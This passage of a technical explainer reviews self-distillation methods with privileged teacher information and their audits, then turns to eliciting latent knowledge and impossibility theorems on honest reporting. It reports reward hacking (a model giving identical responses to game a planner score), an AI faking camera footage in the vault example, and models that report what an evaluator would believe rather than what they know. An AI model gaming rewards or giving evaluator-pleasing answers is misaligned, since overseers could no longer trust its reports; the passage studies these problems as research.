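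| On-policy context distillation (Ye and colleagues) | Student | Teacher's token probabilities | Student |
| Self-distillation (Zhao and colleagues) | Student | Frozen teacher's token probabilities | Student |
| Self-distillation (Penaloza and colleagues) | Student | Reward and teacher's token probabilities | Student, whose weights the teacher shares |
| π-Distill | Teacher | Reward, with a penalty for divergence | Teacher, student or both |

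Self-distillation without a reward needs much less generated text. In Zhao and colleagues' comparison, it sampled one short attempt per problem, while reinforcement learning sampled eight attempts of up to 16,000 tokens. Robert and Qader warn that this doesn't make each training step faster. With a model of 8 billion parameters and an equal budget, a self-distillation step took 20.6 seconds, compared with 11.2 for reinforcement learning.

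For predicting flaws, whether a method uses a reward matters more. Without a reward, the student learns only to match the teacher, even when the teacher misreads an audit report. With a reward based on the audit verdict, the gold label also affects training directly. If the model outputs only a probability, without any analysis, these methods offer little beyond ordinary training on the audits and generalised distillation.

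### Results on travel planning and customer service

Penaloza and colleagues used two benchmarks in which a model calls tools over many turns. In Travel Planner, the model plans trips under constraints such as a budget, with 45 training tasks and 180 test tasks. In τ-Bench, it serves a shop's customers, with 500 training tasks and 115 test tasks. Another 50 test tasks involve airline bookings, which never appeared in training. The table gives Qwen3-8B's success rates in per cent, averaged over three runs.

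| Training | Travel Planner | Shop | Airline |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.6 | 3.4 | 6.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (RL) | 27.5 | 23.9 | 6.7 |
| Fine-tuning on actions, then RL | 31.3 | 23.5 | 6.0 |
| Fine-tuning on actions and reasoning, then RL | 32.3 | 29.1 | 8.0 |
| On-policy self-distillation | 37.5 | 27.3 | 14.0 |
| π-Distill, α = 0 | 40.7 | 31.1 | 12.0 |
| π-Distill, α = 0.5 | 41.1 | 30.6 | 7.3 |
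| π-Distill, α = 1 | 44.1 | 29.7 | 9.3 |

On Travel Planner, the best variant did almost as well as DeepSeek, which scored 45.0%. It also beat fine-tuning on DeepSeek's full reasoning, even though its teacher was given only DeepSeek's actions. On the shop tasks, the lead over that baseline was 2 points, or about two tasks, and DeepSeek scored far higher, at 51.3%. The airline scores are very uncertain because one task is worth 2 points and the standard deviation between runs reached 6 points.

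Smaller or weaker models gained less. With Qwen3-4B, the best variant beat fine-tuning on reasoning by 7 points on Travel Planner and by 2 on the shop tasks, but two of the three settings of $\alpha$ scored slightly below fine-tuning there. R1-Distill-Llama-8B failed every task at first, even with the hidden information, so Penaloza and colleagues fine-tuned it on DeepSeek's reasoning before applying their methods. After that, π-Distill at $\alpha = 0$ scored 7.9% on Travel Planner, while ordinary reinforcement learning from the same starting point scored 12.4%.

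Penaloza and colleagues took each run's best score on the test tasks, whenever it occurred, and averaged these scores. This raises every method's score. They also tried π-Distill with three kinds of hidden information and report its results with the best one, which gave it more chances of a high score, although they tuned the baselines too. These choices could explain a 2-point lead on the shop tasks, but the 11.8-point lead on Travel Planner is too large to explain this way.

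The best models from the shop tasks were then tested further from their training, on seven datasets of questions to answer with a search tool. Plain reinforcement learning left every model worse than before training. With Qwen3-8B, on-policy self-distillation and π-Distill at $\alpha = 0$ and $0.5$ did better than fine-tuning on reasoning. With Qwen3-4B, fine-tuning on reasoning did best, and on-policy self-distillation made the model considerably worse. With the Llama model, the two new methods mostly preserved its ability without adding to it.

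Penaloza and colleagues had to fix the rewards before any of this worked. Travel Planner's original scoring gave a model points for meeting easy requirements, and training produced a model that gave the same response to every request, even as its score rose steadily. The code company's reward would have a similar fault if it counted the length of an analysis or the reviewer's approval. A better-informed teacher would probably help the student exploit such a reward sooner.

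They also looked for leaks by counting words such as "hint" and "secret" in the model's text. The teacher used these words more often as training went on. A penalty reduced this somewhat without affecting success rates, and the student didn't use the words more often in testing. This is more reassuring than the result from Yang and colleagues, whose students began to cite a solution they hadn't seen. But a word count can't detect a student that relies on a hidden fact without mentioning where it came from.

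### Choosing what the teacher sees

Penaloza and colleagues compared kinds of hidden information on two measures that can be computed before training. The first is usefulness, the model's success rate with the information minus its success rate without it. The second is the KL divergence between the model's output distributions with and without the information. Useful information can still be hard for the student to learn from if it makes the teacher write text the student would never produce.

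Which measure matters more depends on the method. At $\alpha = 0$, a small divergence was the best predictor of success. On τ-Bench, tool names changed the model's text least and always gave the best results. Usefulness also mattered. On Travel Planner, some hidden information initially made Qwen3-8B worse, and the student learned from bad examples because this variant doesn't train the teacher directly. At $\alpha = 1$, the teacher could learn to use information that was initially harmful, but results usually got worse as the divergence grew.

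At $\alpha = 0.5$, π-Distill was the best variant in six or seven of 16 comparisons (the paper gives both numbers) and the worst in only one. Penaloza and colleagues recommend this value to anyone who can't try several. The penalty weight $\beta$ also needs some tuning. A value above zero was important for the best performance in 17 of 21 configurations, mainly where training updated the teacher.

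On-policy self-distillation did best with the most detailed information, usually the full tool calls, even when the divergence was large. Detail plausibly does less harm here because the student writes the text, so the teacher can't lead the student far from what it would normally write. But with Qwen3-8B on the shop tasks, the full tool calls had the largest divergence and gave the worst result, even though they helped the untrained teacher.

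In *What Should a Self-Teacher See?*, Tian, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested the choice more directly by varying only what the teacher saw. They used self-distillation without a reward on 29,434 mathematics problems. Some teachers saw the full solution or only the final answer. Others saw information that a larger model had derived from the solution, which was either a named strategy, a framing of the problem that doesn't depend on a method, or only a category such as an area of mathematics. The table gives the average of the best scores on three competitions, in per cent.

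| What the teacher sees | Average length in tokens | 1.7 billion parameters | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | | 35.9 | 60.3 | 62.1 |
| Full solution | 657 | 43.9 | 63.4 | 66.7 |
| Strategy | 39 | 40.8 | 64.1 | 68.2 |
| Framing | 25 | 42.8 | 64.8 | 66.9 |
| Category | 18 | 43.6 | 64.6 | 67.2 |
| Final answer | | 42.1 | 63.6 | 66.8 |

The smallest model learned most from a teacher given the full solution, whereas the larger models learned slightly more from a teacher given a short description. Tian and colleagues suggest that a weak teacher needs the worked steps because it can't reconstruct them, while a stronger teacher does better when it isn't tied to a particular derivation. The results fit this explanation, but teacher and student size varied together in the study, so it's unclear whether the teacher's size or the student's matters.

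The differences are small. A gain of 1.4 points is little more than one problem out of ninety, and the strategy's lead at 8 billion parameters comes from one run. Tian and colleagues repeated the training with three random seeds for the full solution, the framing and the category. At the two larger sizes, the framing and the category stayed ahead of the full solution on average, but by at most 1 point on the same best-score measure. No description was best on all four of the other reasoning tests.

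The full solution also produced the largest initial divergence at every model size, but it was the best choice only for the smallest model. The divergence can rule out information with no effect or an extreme effect, but it can't rank the options in between.

Usefulness is a better guide when measured where the student needs help. Hossain and colleagues took unfinished attempts that had led a 1.7-billion-parameter student to a wrong answer, and had the teacher continue them. The teacher reached the right answer in 77% of cases with the correct solution in its prompt and 32% with an unrelated solution, compared with 37% for the student. But a teacher that can turn a failed attempt into a correct one may still not give useful advice token by token. *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (2026) is one of several audits that dispute how much the hidden information contributes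 to the gains.

The code company could show its teacher the audit verdict, the kind of flaw, the line where the flaw is, or the full report. A teacher that sees only the verdict will reach the correct conclusion but has to invent the reasons, which could be wrong. The full report contains real reasons, but some may depend on files the student can't see. The line number seems a good first choice because it directs the teacher to evidence in the patch. Clean patches have no flawed line, so a line number would give away the verdict unless the company also provided one for clean patches, such as the line the auditor checked most carefully.

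### When the teacher stops using its information

A teacher can also learn to ignore its hidden information. This happened in π-Distill at $\alpha = 1$ on the shop tasks, when the teacher saw only the names of the tools. Early in training, the divergence between teacher and student dropped almost to zero, so the two were writing nearly the same text from different prompts. The model then did worse than with ordinary reinforcement learning.

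The collapse also happened with $\beta = 0$, so the penalty for differing from the student doesn't fully explain it. A more likely explanation is that the tool names added so little that the shared weights could earn the reward just as well without them. Penaloza and colleagues also measured the penalty against a fixed copy of the original model instead of the current student, which made the results worse and sometimes ruined training. It isn't clear why a teacher that doesn't use the hidden information should do worse than ordinary reinforcement learning, rather than equally well.

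The divergence can fall either because the teacher has stopped using the report or because the student has learned to answer as well as the teacher. To find out which has happened, the company can track the success rates of both on audited patches outside the training data. If the student has caught up, its success rate will have risen towards the teacher's initial rate. If the teacher has stopped using the report, giving it another patch's report won't change its answers, and its success rate will be no higher than that of a model trained without reports.

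Robert and Qader describe a gradual collapse in on-policy self-distillation, in which the student keeps fewer and fewer ways of reasoning. They cite performance losses of up to 17% on models that already reason at length. In *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026), one such model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, got worse whether its teacher saw a full solution, only the answer or an unrelated problem. Changing the hidden information won't fix a failure like this, so the company would do better to choose another method or starting model.

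The models in these experiments had at most 8 billion parameters, and nearly all the tasks had answers that a program could check. The company's training audits contain only 75 flaws, which is far less to learn from than the mathematics studies had, and a student could memorise the flawed patches. It would be sensible to start with generalised distillation, which can use the 98,000 unaudited patches. Adding a teacher that writes analyses would make sense only if engineers need the reasons as well as the probability.

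## Checking whether the hidden information did the teaching

Suppose the code company trains a student with a teacher that reads audit reports, and the student then finds more flaws than the untrained model. The reports may have contributed little to this improvement. Training also gave the student practice at the output format, changed the length of its analyses, and exposed it to a teacher that may have reasoned more carefully for reasons unrelated to the reports. Any of these could raise the score on its own.

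### Control conditions

To separate these causes, the company has to train more students. One control student learns from a teacher that sees only the patch. Another learns from a teacher that reads the report on a different patch, which keeps the length and style of the prompt but removes the relevant facts. The starting weights, patches, number of steps, random seeds and rule for choosing the final version must all be the same. If $S$ is a student's score on unseen patches, then

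$$S_{\text{report}} - S_{\text{untrained}} = (S_{\text{report}} - S_{\text{no report}}) + (S_{\text{no report}} - S_{\text{untrained}}).$$

Only the first bracket measures what the reports contributed.

In self-distillation, removing the hidden information can make the teacher and student identical, so the loss is zero and training changes nothing. Many experiments avoid this because their teacher has a second advantage. Qwen3 models can write a long block of reasoning before they respond (thinking on) or respond directly (thinking off), though a direct response may still include some steps. The original recipe for on-policy self-distillation uses a teacher with thinking on and a student with thinking off, so the student can learn from the teacher even when the teacher isn't given a solution.

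### An audit in four stages

Qiu and Agarwal (2026) used such controls in *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance*. They trained Qwen3 models of three sizes on 3,200 mathematics problems, with a frozen copy of each model as its teacher, and followed the effect of a worked solution through four stages:

1. Source: can the teacher use the solution?
2. Encoding: does the solution make the teacher's token probabilities better training targets?
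3. Transmission: does the student learn from these targets?
4. Expression: does the student apply what it learned when it writes without the solution?

For the first stage, they picked problems that the model had failed in all 12 earlier attempts. They also cut off attempts just after an error and had the teacher continue them. The table gives the teacher's success rate as a percentage, with thinking on.

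| Task and hidden information | 1.7 billion parameters | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard problem, none | 2.93 | 1.14 | 0.00 |
| Hard problem, another problem's solution | 1.13 | 1.70 | 1.43 |
| Hard problem, its own solution | 40.54 | 64.20 | 58.57 |
| After an error, none | 48.50 | 66.00 | 63.00 |
| After an error, another problem's solution | 41.50 | 51.00 | 53.50 |
| After an error, its own solution | 74.50 | 88.50 | 88.50 |

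Giving the teacher the right solution helped a great deal and giving it the wrong one didn't, so the teacher was using the solution's content. But on the hard problems, a third of the improved answers were close copies of the supplied solution, and fewer than half were self-contained.

The teachers were also poor at finding mistakes. When asked whether an unfinished attempt was correct so far, teachers with the solution flagged only 13.0% to 25.5% of the attempts that contained an error. The two larger models flagged fewer with the solution than without it. Some replies were unreadable and counted as wrong, which probably explains part of the shortfall. Still, a teacher can evidently rescue a failed attempt by following the solution without recognising what went wrong. A teacher with an audit report might likewise reach the right verdict without noticing where the student misread the code.

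At the Encoding stage, the solution changed the teacher's token probabilities in every setting, but the changes didn't reliably favour correct work. In most settings, the divergence between teacher and student distinguished wrong attempts from right ones hardly better than chance. Qiu and Agarwal also had the student write four continuations from a point just before an error, and picked the one that the informed teacher favoured most relative to the student. For the smallest model, this gave a success rate of 63.1%, compared with 57.4% when they picked the continuation the student found most likely. For the larger models, it made no reliable difference. These tests are coarse, since a teacher could guide the student well on single tokens without ranking whole attempts well.

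The Transmission results are the strongest evidence against the idea that students learn from the solutions shown to their teachers. After 100 steps, students whose teachers saw only the problem scored higher than students whose teachers saw the solution, by 15.21 points at 4 billion parameters and 8.60 points at 8 billion. At 1.7 billion the difference was 1.36 points, with an interval that includes zero. These results are for a teacher with thinking on and a student with thinking off, both in training and in the test. With thinking on in the test, the differences were small and mixed. After only 20 steps, students whose teachers saw the solution were ahead by 1 to 2 points.

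Qiu and Agarwal call this pattern reasoning arbitrage. The student seems to learn to do with thinking off some of what the same model can already do with thinking on, which requires no solution. They do not establish the mechanism. The transfer is incomplete. On problems that the models had failed in all 16 attempts with thinking off, 16 passes through the data raised the thinking-off success rate to between 3% and 7%. With thinking on, the same trained models solved 62% to 78% of these problems. But the problem sets were small, so the 16 passes amounted to at most about 30 updates.

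In the last stage, they trained students on corrections of the students' own errors, which a teacher had written with access to the solution. The students became better at predicting such corrections, but no better at recovering from errors when they wrote freely. When corrections replaced all the usual training, the average score on five competitions fell below the untrained model's by 7.25 points at 4 billion parameters and 2.42 points at 8 billion. The test of recovery used only 25 and 20 problems, most of which the untrained models could already solve, so it could easily have missed a modest benefit.

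### How much a solution adds

A second study with similar controls found that the hidden information made a small positive contribution. In *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?*, Zhang, Chow and colleagues wrote six versions of the hidden information for each of 5,319 problems. All six ended with the same answer but ranged from the answer alone (13 tokens) to a complete record of the reasoning (4,916 tokens). The table shows how many percentage points Qwen3-1.7B improved over the untrained model after 100 steps, when tested with thinking on.

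| What the teacher sees | Improvement |
|---|---|
| Only the problem | 1.80 |
| Another problem's answer | 1.67 |
| The right answer | 2.41 |
| A polished solution | 3.10 |
| The complete reasoning | 2.38 |

Even in the best result, more than half of the gain did not depend on the solution. The polished solution added 1.30 points (95% interval 0.20 to 2.41), but this is not significant after correcting for the six versions tested. In another model, SmolLM3-3B, the complete reasoning added 2.0 points after 50 steps. By step 100, every SmolLM3 student in the comparison was worse than the untrained model, though the complete reasoning made the decline smaller.

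The ranking reversed when the same students had to answer directly. SmolLM3's 2.0-point advantage became a 10.63-point deficit, and the Qwen student trained without a solution beat the one trained with the complete reasoning by 10.81 points. This agrees with Qiu and Agarwal's result for thinking off. The Qwen students that did better also wrote longer responses, and the order reversed again when Zhang, Chow and colleagues graded only the first 4,096 tokens. Two companies could therefore reach opposite conclusions if they tested in different modes or with different length limits.

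The results also depended on what the students wrote during training. In both model families, the hidden information that had been associated with improvements was associated with declines when the students practised with thinking on.

### Why larger models gained less

Hossain and colleagues found that standard on-policy self-distillation helped less as models grew, which they attribute to where the teacher outperforms the student. The 1.7-billion-parameter teacher has a large lead in rescuing failed attempts, as described earlier, but only a small one on attempts that were already heading for a correct answer, where it succeeds in 99% of cases and the student in 95%. At 4 billion parameters, the teacher's lead on failed attempts is smaller, at 67% against the student's 50%. Yet about 70% of training goes to attempts that never reach a correct answer, mostly because they hit the length limit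 first. On those attempts, the teacher relies most on information that the student can't have.

Their remedy, OASIS, keeps the loss but changes the text it applies to. The student makes eight attempts at each problem, a program checks the final answers, and training uses only the shortest correct attempt. The teacher receives another of the student's attempts at the same problem, usually one that failed the check, instead of a written solution. The table gives average scores on three competitions.

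| | 1.7 billion parameters | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, per cent | 37.10 | 59.86 | 62.64 |
| Standard method, gain in points | 3.05 | 1.98 | 0.14 |
| OASIS, gain in points | 3.64 | 3.84 | 3.19 |

Reinforcement learning with the same answer checker gained at most 0.60 points, so the checker alone doesn't explain the result. OASIS seems to work by using hidden information for little more than choosing the attempts. It also takes a lot of compute. At the smallest size, it generated 43.5 million tokens, compared with 2.76 million for the standard method.

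The decline in the standard method's gain as models get larger is less certain than the table suggests. Each model at the two larger sizes comes from a single training run. In a second comparison, the standard method trained for longer on larger batches and reached 64.8% at 8 billion parameters, about 2 points above the untrained model's score in the table. *MASS* (Liu, Noroozi and Madhow, 2026) reports gains of 4.2, 1.5 and 3.0 points for the standard method at the same three sizes, which do not decline steadily.

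### Leakage

Training with hidden information can also damage a student through leakage, where the student behaves as if it had seen information that only its teacher saw. Yang and colleagues give an example in which the student's prompt contains a statistics problem but no solution. The student works through the problem, writes that "the reference solution" gives a different answer, and rechecks its calculation as a result.

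Narrower training targets did not prevent the leakage. One version trained the student only on the token to which the teacher gave the highest probability, and another only on the token to which the student itself gave the highest probability. Leakage increased over 100 steps in both, as it did in the standard method. It was worst with the teacher's top token, which depends entirely on the teacher's input, and mildest with the student's.

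Yang and colleagues' fix, called RLSD, takes the direction of learning from a reward for the correct answer. The teacher only adjusts how strongly each token counts. Let $A$ be positive for an attempt that did better than others at the same problem and negative for one that did worse. For token $y_t$, with probability $P_T(y_t)$ under the teacher and $P_S(y_t)$ under the student, the adjusted value is

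$$\hat A_t = A\,\big[(1-\lambda) + \lambda\,\mathrm{clip}(w_t,\,0.8,\,1.2)\big], \qquad w_t = \left(\frac{P_T(y_t)}{P_S(y_t)}\right)^{\mathrm{sign}(A)}.$$

The clip function keeps $w_t$ between 0.8 and 1.2, so the teacher can change how much credit or blame a token gets but cannot turn one into the other. Tokens that the teacher favours get more credit in a successful attempt and less blame in a failed one.

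On five tests of reasoning about images and text, the untrained model averaged 51.5%, the standard method 52.5%, ordinary reinforcement learning 53.9% and RLSD 56.2%. RLSD's 2.3-point lead over reinforcement learning is surprisingly large for such a small change. The weight $\lambda$ starts at 0.5, so the teacher can change a token's credit by at most 10%, and $\lambda$ falls to zero over the first 50 of 200 steps. The main comparison doesn't include a version of RLSD whose teacher sees the answer to a different problem, so it doesn't show that the hidden answer caused the lead.

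In RLSD, the hidden answer can't reverse the update for any single token, but it still changes the relative sizes of the updates and therefore their sum. Yang and colleagues' claim that RLSD is structurally immune to leakage thus seems too strong.

It is also unclear how much leakage hurts performance. In Yang and colleagues' final results, the standard method scores slightly above the untrained model on all five tests. *CEPO* (2026) reports that the standard method and its variant SDPO score below the untrained model on four of five tests.

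Counting telltale words misses some leaks, so the code company should also look for definite claims about files outside the patch. The student's probabilities can also reveal leakage. If the patch alone supports only a 30% chance of a flaw, a student that has learned to act as if it had read the report answers close to 0 or 100%, and is often wrong on new patches.

### Lost expressions of uncertainty

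A teacher model that is given the answer is likely to write words like "wait" and "perhaps" less often, and a student trained to imitate it may do the same. *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (Kim, Luo and colleagues, 2026) counted ten such words in a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model's answers to 100 problems that it sometimes solved. When the full solution was added to the model's prompt, the count fell from 182.5 per answer to 8.8, and the length fell from about 13,000 tokens to about 1,900.

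They then fine-tuned the model on 800 correct answers of one kind or the other. The table shows its percentage scores on three mathematics tests.

| Training answers | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.79 | 37.92 | 92.19 |
| Written without help | 51.04 | 40.00 | 90.93 |
| Written with the solution in view | 20.21 | 12.71 | 65.52 |

All the training answers were correct, so checking the final answers would not have revealed the problem. But the two sets differ in length as well as in expressed uncertainty, so the damage could come from teaching the model to stop reasoning too soon.

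Other experiments tried to isolate the effect of words that express uncertainty. When Kim and colleagues penalised these words during ordinary reinforcement learning, performance fell, though less than with self-distillation, and the answers again became shorter. *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026) fine-tuned models on their own reasoning with the expressions of uncertainty suppressed. One model's score on the 30 problems of AIME 2024 fell from 50% to 30%, and three other models also got worse.

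Zhang, Chow and colleagues found evidence against a simple version of this explanation. In their Qwen model, the informed teacher lowered the probability of words such as "wait" both in the setting where students improved and in the setting where they got worse. Relaxing the loss at these words barely changed how often the students used them. The words probably result from the model checking its work, and keeping them wouldn't by itself preserve the checking.

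The harm also depends on how varied the task is. In chemistry, the same kind of self-distillation shortened answers and improved scores. Kim and colleagues point out that the 2,400 chemistry questions came from only six types, which the test questions shared. Their mathematics training set had 14,000 different problems, and the tests used new ones. A student model can safely leave out expressions of doubt when it answers a familiar kind of question. Security flaws are probably more like the mathematics problems, especially the flaws that the reviewer misses.

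The final probability, which matters most to the company, can stay accurate even if the analysis stops expressing uncertainty. This is harder when the model writes the analysis first, because the analysis influences the probability. A model that has just written that a function definitely fails to check its input is unlikely to put the chance of a flaw at 30%.

### Testing the proposed fixes

The easiest fix is to freeze the teacher's weights. If they follow the student's, the teacher becomes more confident as the student does, which then makes the student even more confident. Kim and colleagues found that even slow updates to the teacher worsened the drop in performance. They also found that removing the long reasoning from the solution and keeping only its short final part reduced the damage on new problems, but the students still scored below the untrained model.

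In MASS, Liu and colleagues hide different random parts of the solution from several copies of the teacher, then train the student on the average of their predictions. The average counts for less in training where hiding other parts could easily have changed it. At 8 billion parameters, the untrained model scored 66.0%, the standard method 69.0% and MASS 73.2%. MASS also kept more of the words that express uncertainty. The main comparison doesn't include a student whose teacher lacks the solution, so part of the gain may not come from the solution. Hiding parts of an audit report would also help little if every remaining part still implied the verdict.

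Qiu and Agarwal tested Purified OPSD, which discounts the part of the teacher's signal that comes only from the solution and keeps the target close to the untrained model. With thinking on throughout, it finished 0.74 to 1.86 points above the untrained models, while the standard method finished 1.92 to 3.57 below them. Without the solution, the teacher would have been identical to the student at the start and taught it nothing, so this gain is the clearest evidence in the audit that solutions can contribute something.

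Li, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *DemoPSD*, trust the teacher less where it disagrees with the student. Their target for each token $v$ is

$$\pi_{\text{target}}(v) \propto P_T(v)^{1-\alpha}\,P_S(v)^{\alpha},$$

where $\alpha$ grows with the disagreement. They tested it on science questions, where it beat both reinforcement learning and SDPO, and it held up on a separate science test on which SDPO gradually declined. For finding missed flaws, however, this rule could be a serious mistake. Suppose a student that learned from the reviewer gives a subtle flaw a probability of 2%, and a teacher that has read the audit gives it 90%. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the target is only 30%. The rule can't tell whether the teacher disagrees because it knows something the student could never infer or because the student is wrong.

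*DOPD* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tries to separate the effect of the hidden information from that of the teacher's ability. It uses a separate, stronger model as the teacher, shows the hidden information to both teacher and student, and measures how much their predictions still differ. The remaining difference should reflect ability. When the 20% of tokens with the largest difference were left out, training achieved only about half its usual gain after 100 steps, whereas leaving out the 20% with the smallest difference had little effect. This measure would be useless in self-distillation, because the teacher and student are identical copies and make the same predictions when given the same information.

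### What the mathematics experiments leave open

In a mathematics problem, the question determines the answer, and the models in these studies could already solve many of the problems. Zhang, Chow and colleagues found the largest gains on problems that the untrained model never solved directly but solved 62% of the time with thinking on, so training mostly had to bring out an ability the model already had. The audit reports might contribute far more than the solutions did in these studies if a model has never learned to recognise some kind of flaw, or only leakage if the deciding fact is in another file.

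Checking answers also works much better in mathematics than with patches, because a wrong argument seldom ends in the right number. Keeping only correct attempts therefore removes most bad reasoning. With patches, a verdict of "clean" reached without examining anything passes the check 95% of the time. OASIS would then choose the shortest passing analysis, which is likely to involve the least examination of the patch. The company would also have to compare the reasons with the audit report, or at least require the analysis to name the right line.

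The tests outside mathematics remove only some of these doubts. Purified OPSD beat the standard method by 4.45 and 6.57 points on two programming benchmarks, but running a program shows whether it is correct, and the science questions also have known answers. None of these experiments involves a rare property whose labels are often wrong in the same direction.

The company therefore has to run its own controls, but it has few flaws to run them on. It can compare two training methods by cross-validation on the 75 flaws in its training audits, without using the held-out set. If the two students disagree about 30% of those flaws, the difference between the shares they catch has a standard error of about 6 percentage points, so even a 10-point advantage for the student whose teacher read the reports could be chance. Detecting a true 10-point advantage 80% of the time would require about 235 flaws,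 or 4,700 random audits, more than twice as many as the company can afford.

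## Why a model may report what its evaluator would believe

A student could pass every control described so far and still give wrong answers about flaws that it can recognise. Training rewards a model for matching its labels, so if the labels come from a person who is sometimes wrong, the model can match them best by predicting that person's opinion, including the mistakes. Christiano and colleagues named the goal of getting a model to report what it has worked out instead "eliciting latent knowledge", or ELK. Knowledge is latent when the model uses it internally but doesn't show it in its ordinary output.

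### Two reporters for the vault

In the earlier vault example, the AI system searches many plans and carries out the one whose predicted footage people would rate most highly. This search can select a plan that puts a fake picture in front of the camera, even though nobody designed the system to deceive. Extra cameras make tampering harder, but a powerful enough search might find a plan that fakes the footage from every camera.

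The second output, the reporter, can use the predictor's internal computation to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People can train it only on scenes simple enough that they are sure of the answer. Two very different reporters would answer all the training questions correctly.

An honest reporter translates the predictor's internal state into human terms. Suppose the predictor represents what occupies each point in space, while people think of the diamond as being in the vault or in a robber's bag. The honest reporter finds the points that the diamond occupies and converts them into one of these categories. An evaluator simulator takes only the footage and the actions from the predictor and outputs what a person would conclude from them. If a thief has taken the diamond and left a picture of it in front of the camera, the honest reporter answers that the diamond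 is not in the vault, while the simulator answers that it is.

To make the argument precise, Christiano and colleagues suppose that the predictor and the people both reason with Bayesian networks. A Bayesian network is a set of variables connected by arrows, each showing that one variable depends directly on another. Given the values of some variables, one can compute probabilities for the rest. The honest reporter converts variables in the predictor's network into variables in the human one, while the simulator runs the human network on the footage. Real neural networks are much more complicated, but a training method that fails in this simple case can't be reliable in general.

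### Counting errors on the patches

The code company faces the same choice between reporters. Suppose it trains one model on the reviewer's verdicts for the 98,000 unaudited patches and on the 1,500 training audits, and suppose, generously, that the model can recognise every flaw. The table shows how many labels each reporter would get wrong.

| | 98,000 verdicts | 1,500 audits | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
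| Honest reporter | 1,960 | 0 | 1,960 |
| Evaluator simulator | 0 | 30 | 30 |

By this count, the honest reporter does 65 times worse. It scores better only if each audit counts more than 65 times as much as a verdict, because $30w$ must exceed 1,960. The share of missed flaws is 2% in both groups, so it cancels out and leaves the ratio of 98,000 to 1,500, which is about 65. The total weight of the random audits must therefore exceed the total weight of the verdicts, however many flaws the reviewer misses.

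Targeted audits need less weight. If the company spent half its audits on the scanner's top tenth, as described earlier, the training audits would contain 90 missed flaws and the unaudited patches would contain about 1,900, so a weight of about 21 would be enough.

Training with cross-entropy produces a compromise between the two reporters. Suppose audits are random and each counts $w$ times as much as a verdict. For a missed flaw that the model can recognise, the best probability is then $30w/(30w + 1960)$. This rises from the earlier 1.5% at a weight of 1 to 13% at a weight of 10 and 50% at a weight of about 65. Such large weights make it easier for the model to memorise the audits. Using separate outputs for the verdict and the audit, or using a cascade, avoids the conflict.

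Now suppose that the company somehow removes every wrong label, which takes out the 1,960 unaudited patches whose flaws the reviewer missed. Suppose it also leaves out the 30 audited patches where the reviewer missed a flaw, so that it trains only on patches the reviewer judged correctly. Both reporters then fit the remaining 97,510 patches perfectly, and no choice of weights can separate them. They differ only on patches where the reviewer misses a flaw, and the training data no longer contains any. Training therefore stops rewarding copied mistakes, but it also loses the examples that would have rewarded honesty. Something like this happens whenever people label only the cases they find clear.

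Christiano and colleagues regard this tie as more fundamental than the label errors. If training inherently favored the honest reporter when all labels were correct, it would still do so with a few errors. They suggest that if the honest reporter takes 10,000 examples to learn, an error rate well below 1 in 10,000 is tolerable. By the same reasoning, the reviewer's 2% error rate would be tolerable only if far fewer than 50 examples were enough to learn the honest reporter.

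They also suggest reducing errors by penalising an answer only when a person is confident that another is better, and by having a second AI system point out how the person might be wrong. Researchers could also look for the few examples that most affect the reporter's behaviour and check those again. The code company could let its reviewer answer "not sure", though this doesn't help with flaws that he confidently overlooks.

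### Two impossibility theorems

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) formalize this argument in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They describe the world with a causal influence diagram, a Bayesian network with added variables for the model's answers and its reward. A change in conditions, such as a new team submitting patches, changes how some variables behave.

The theorems depend on a distinction between truthful and honest answers. An answer $y$ to a question about a variable $Y$ is truthful if $Y = y$. It is honest if the model itself considers $y$ the most probable value:

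$$P_A(Y = y \mid o) \ge P_A(Y = \hat y \mid o) \quad \text{for every possible value } \hat y.$$

Here $o$ is what the model observes and $P_A$ is the probability according to the model's picture of the world. For example, a football referee relies on linesmen who are right 99% of the time. If he follows them when they are wrong, his decision is honest but not truthful. A second referee overrules a correct report because he wrongly believes that his linesmen take bribes. He is also honest, but his poor picture of the world leads him to a false answer.

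Friedl and colleagues prove that honest and truthful answers coincide if the observations determine the right answer and the model is capable enough. Rewarding true answers would then also reward honesty. But when the evaluator can't observe $Y$, the reward depends on the evaluator's verdict $E$ on which answer is true. An answer earns 1 if it matches $E$ and 0 otherwise.

The first theorem states that if the evaluator makes learnable mistakes in training, every model that answers optimally in training is dishonest and gives the evaluator's answers. A mistake is learnable if, given what the model observes, the most probable verdict differs from the most probable truth. When the two differ, predicting the verdict earns more reward, so an optimal model predicts the verdict. By an earlier result, a model this capable also has an accurate picture of the world, so it gives an answer that it doesn't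 believe.

A reviewer who overlooks all subtle flaws makes learnable mistakes once the model can recognise subtle flaws. A careless reviewer who has a 60% chance of catching any flaw, and never flags a clean patch, also makes learnable mistakes. Suppose that a patch has a 70% chance of being flawed, given what the model can see. The chance that the reviewer flags it is 0.6 × 0.7, or 42%, so the model's best guess is that the patch is flawed but the reviewer will call it clean. The same happens for every patch whose probability of a flaw is between 50% and 83%. Friedl and colleagues note that unpredictable mistakes may leave the incentive for honesty intact. That holds if labels flip equally often in both directions and fewer than half of them flip, but not if the reviewer's mistakes all go one way.

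The second theorem covers perfect feedback. It assumes that the evaluator is always right in training but would be wrong under some other conditions, and that training does not favor any of the models that answer optimally in training over the others. Under these assumptions, training may produce an evaluator simulator instead of an honest model.

To prove this, Friedl and colleagues compare the goal of giving the true answer with the goal of giving the answer that the evaluator believes. Both goals lead to the same answers in training, so a model that pursues the second is optimal there. Under the new conditions, that model repeats the evaluator's mistakes. Training that may produce any optimal model may therefore produce this one. Their example is similar to the code company's problem. An engineer labels every training example correctly, and the model must then judge code whose faults are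 too subtle for the engineer to notice.

### What the theorems assume

The second theorem depends almost entirely on the assumption of indifference. Training is indifferent between two models if, for all the developers know, it may produce either one. If training is indifferent between all models with a perfect training score, the theorem's conclusion follows almost immediately, because the simulator is one of those models.

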